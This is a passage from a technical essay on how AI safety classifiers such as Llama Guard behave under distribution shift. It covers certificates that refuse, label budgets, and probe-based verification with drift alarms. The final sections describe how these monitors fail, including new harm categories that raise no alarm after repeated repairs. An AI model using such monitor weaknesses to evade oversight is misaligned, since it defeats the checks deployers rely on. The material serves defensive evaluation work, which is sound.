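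Samples from S and T can be perfectly separable even if the two distributions overlap. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and Leong used 500 examples, few enough for a linear rule to overfit. As a check, Leong randomly split Text-Moderation embeddings from a single source into two groups. A logistic regression trained to tell them apart correctly classified 94% of its training examples, but its AUROC on new ones was 0.53, close to guessing. The weights collapsed only partially, with 30% at the minimum. Reducing the dimension prevents this overfitting but may discard features that are needed for covariate shift to hold.

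### Certificates that can refuse

A method that can abstain can guarantee low target error without assuming in advance that the shift is mild. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) define such a method in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It runs a test, and if the test accepts, it returns a classifier whose target error is guaranteed to be low. The test must accept with high probability whenever the source and target inputs have the same distribution, so it can't reject everything.

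A simplified argument for linear classifiers shows how this can work. Suppose S is a standard Gaussian and the correct label is always the sign of w*·x. Let ŵ be the learned weights, scale both vectors to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. For some unit vector u at right angles to ŵ,

w*·x = cos θ (ŵ·x) + sin θ (u·x).

The two classifiers can disagree on x only if |ŵ·x| ≤ tan θ · |u·x|. For any distance t, this means that x lies within t of the learned boundary or that |u·x| is at least t/tan θ. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of the latter, so

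target error ≤ P_T(|ŵ·x| ≤ t) + M tan²θ / t²,

where M is the top eigenvalue of Σ_T.

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate M and the share of inputs near the boundary. Source labels are enough to estimate θ, because the source error is θ/π. With a source error of 0.1%, M = 10 and 4.8% of target inputs within 0.06 of the boundary, the target error is at most 7.5%. If 30% of target inputs were that close, this bound would be 33%, and a developer who needed an error of at most 10% would have to reject the classifier.

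For this source, M is the covariance ratio κ, so the certificate can accept a T that lies far from S. The certificate also counts the inputs close to the learned boundary, whereas the earlier margin bound assumed that few inputs lie close to the correct boundary, which nobody can observe.

The paper's guarantees still require strong assumptions about S and the labels. They cover source inputs that are Gaussian or spread evenly over the corners of a cube. Language-model activations are neither, so no safety probe has such a certificate yet.

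Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, make no assumption that the rule is linear. Their certificate is for an operator who wants to automate at least a share β of decisions, with at most a share α of the automatic decisions wrong. Let A(x) be 1 if the system decides x automatically and 0 if it passes x to a person, and let L be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The error limit holds if

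E_S[r(x) A(x) (L − α)] ≤ 0,

and the automation target holds if the average of A(x) over T is at least β. The method tests both conditions with a margin for sampling error, for a list of thresholds fixed in advance. It certifies a threshold that passes both tests, and refuses if none does.

The labelled source data are used to check the error limit α, and the unlabelled target data are used to check the automation target β. Let s be the gap between β and the largest share of inputs that the system could automate at error α, and let γ be how far the error rate exceeds α for the riskiest inputs within that largest share. Up to constants and logarithms, a certificate needs β/(γs)² labelled source examples and β/s² unlabelled target inputs. For β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, these formulas give 5,000 and 200. Both numbers grow quickly as β approaches the largest achievable share, because s becomes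 small.

These figures assume that r(x) is known. Liu and colleagues tested their certificates in 1,024 simulated settings. With known ratios, the method certified a threshold in 583 settings. With estimated ratios and an allowance for their error, it certified one in only 8. Neither version certified a threshold that violated its guarantee. A method that treated the estimates as exact had statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

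Even the 8 certificates assume that r(x) is constant within groups of inputs that the developer defined in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If only an upper limit on r(x) is known, then for any amount of data there are settings where the promise is comfortably achievable but a valid method issues no certificate at least half of the time. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method issued no certificate. A later analysis suggested that the system could not have met the automation target at that error rate anyway.

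### What a few hundred labels buy

Labelling a random sample of target inputs needs none of these assumptions. If a classifier's accuracy on T is 90%, then n random labels measure it to within

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

with 95% confidence. For a margin of 3 points, n is 385. The number doesn't depend on the number of activations, on how far T is from S or on whether the labelling rule has changed, as long as the annotators follow the deployer's policy.

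Measuring how many harmful inputs a classifier misses takes more labels than measuring its accuracy. If 1% of inputs are harmful, 385 random inputs contain about four harmful ones. Measuring a true-positive rate of 90% to within 3 points takes 385 harmful inputs, or about 38,500 random labels. If flagged and unflagged inputs are labelled separately, 385 flagged inputs are enough to measure precision, but the harmful inputs among the unflagged ones are still hard to find. If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged inputs and find nothing harmful, they can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of unflagged inputs are harmful, but that could still be about a tenth of all harmful inputs.

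Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification combines an alarm with a small label budget. It adds two linear probes to an existing safety classifier, one for inputs that the classifier calls safe and one for those it calls unsafe. Each probe reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the deployer's policy. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. On two datasets and three classifiers, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. (A language model supplied the labels. It agreed with human annotators on 92% to 93% of items.)

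The same estimates trigger an alarm when low ones become more common. The deployer then labels 300 recent items to refit the probes and another 300 to check the result. The new probes pass if their recall and their share of wrongly blocked items are each no more than 5 points worse than before the drift. If they fail, the deployer labels 300 more and tries again, up to four rounds and 1,500 labels in all. If the probes still fail, the remaining option is to fine-tune the classifier itself.

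Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm gradually entered the traffic of Llama Guard 3. Refitting the probes succeeded in 79 episodes, 64 of which needed only one round. The median number of labels used was 600. Without the budget limit, refitting succeeded in 87 episodes. In the other 13, the probes failed no matter how many of the available labels were used.

"Repair" may be too strong a word for many of these successes. Recall improved in 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In many cases the labels mainly confirmed that the system was still within its tolerance. That confirmation is useful but rough, because with 300 labels the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. In one episode the refitted probes failed the check on 300 items but passed when Sandoval and Topcu tested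 them on 2,820.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores could easily replace the probe alarm. It also detected all 100 simulated attacks, typically when they made up 13.4% of traffic, compared with 11.5% for the probes. It gave no false alarms in 90 streams without drift, while the probes gave 14. Sandoval and Topcu also turned the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues into an alarm, which went off falsely in all 90 streams. The share of low-confidence inputs was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in later traffic with no attack, and this small difference was enough to trigger the alarm.

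Waiting for an alarm before collecting labels is risky. In five longer simulations, new attack categories arrived one after another, and each successful repair added the latest category to the traffic the monitor treated as normal. Two of the five ended with a category that raised no alarm, so the deployer collected no labels and couldn't tell whether the system was missing it. Labelling a random sample on a fixed schedule would have provided some evidence in both cases.
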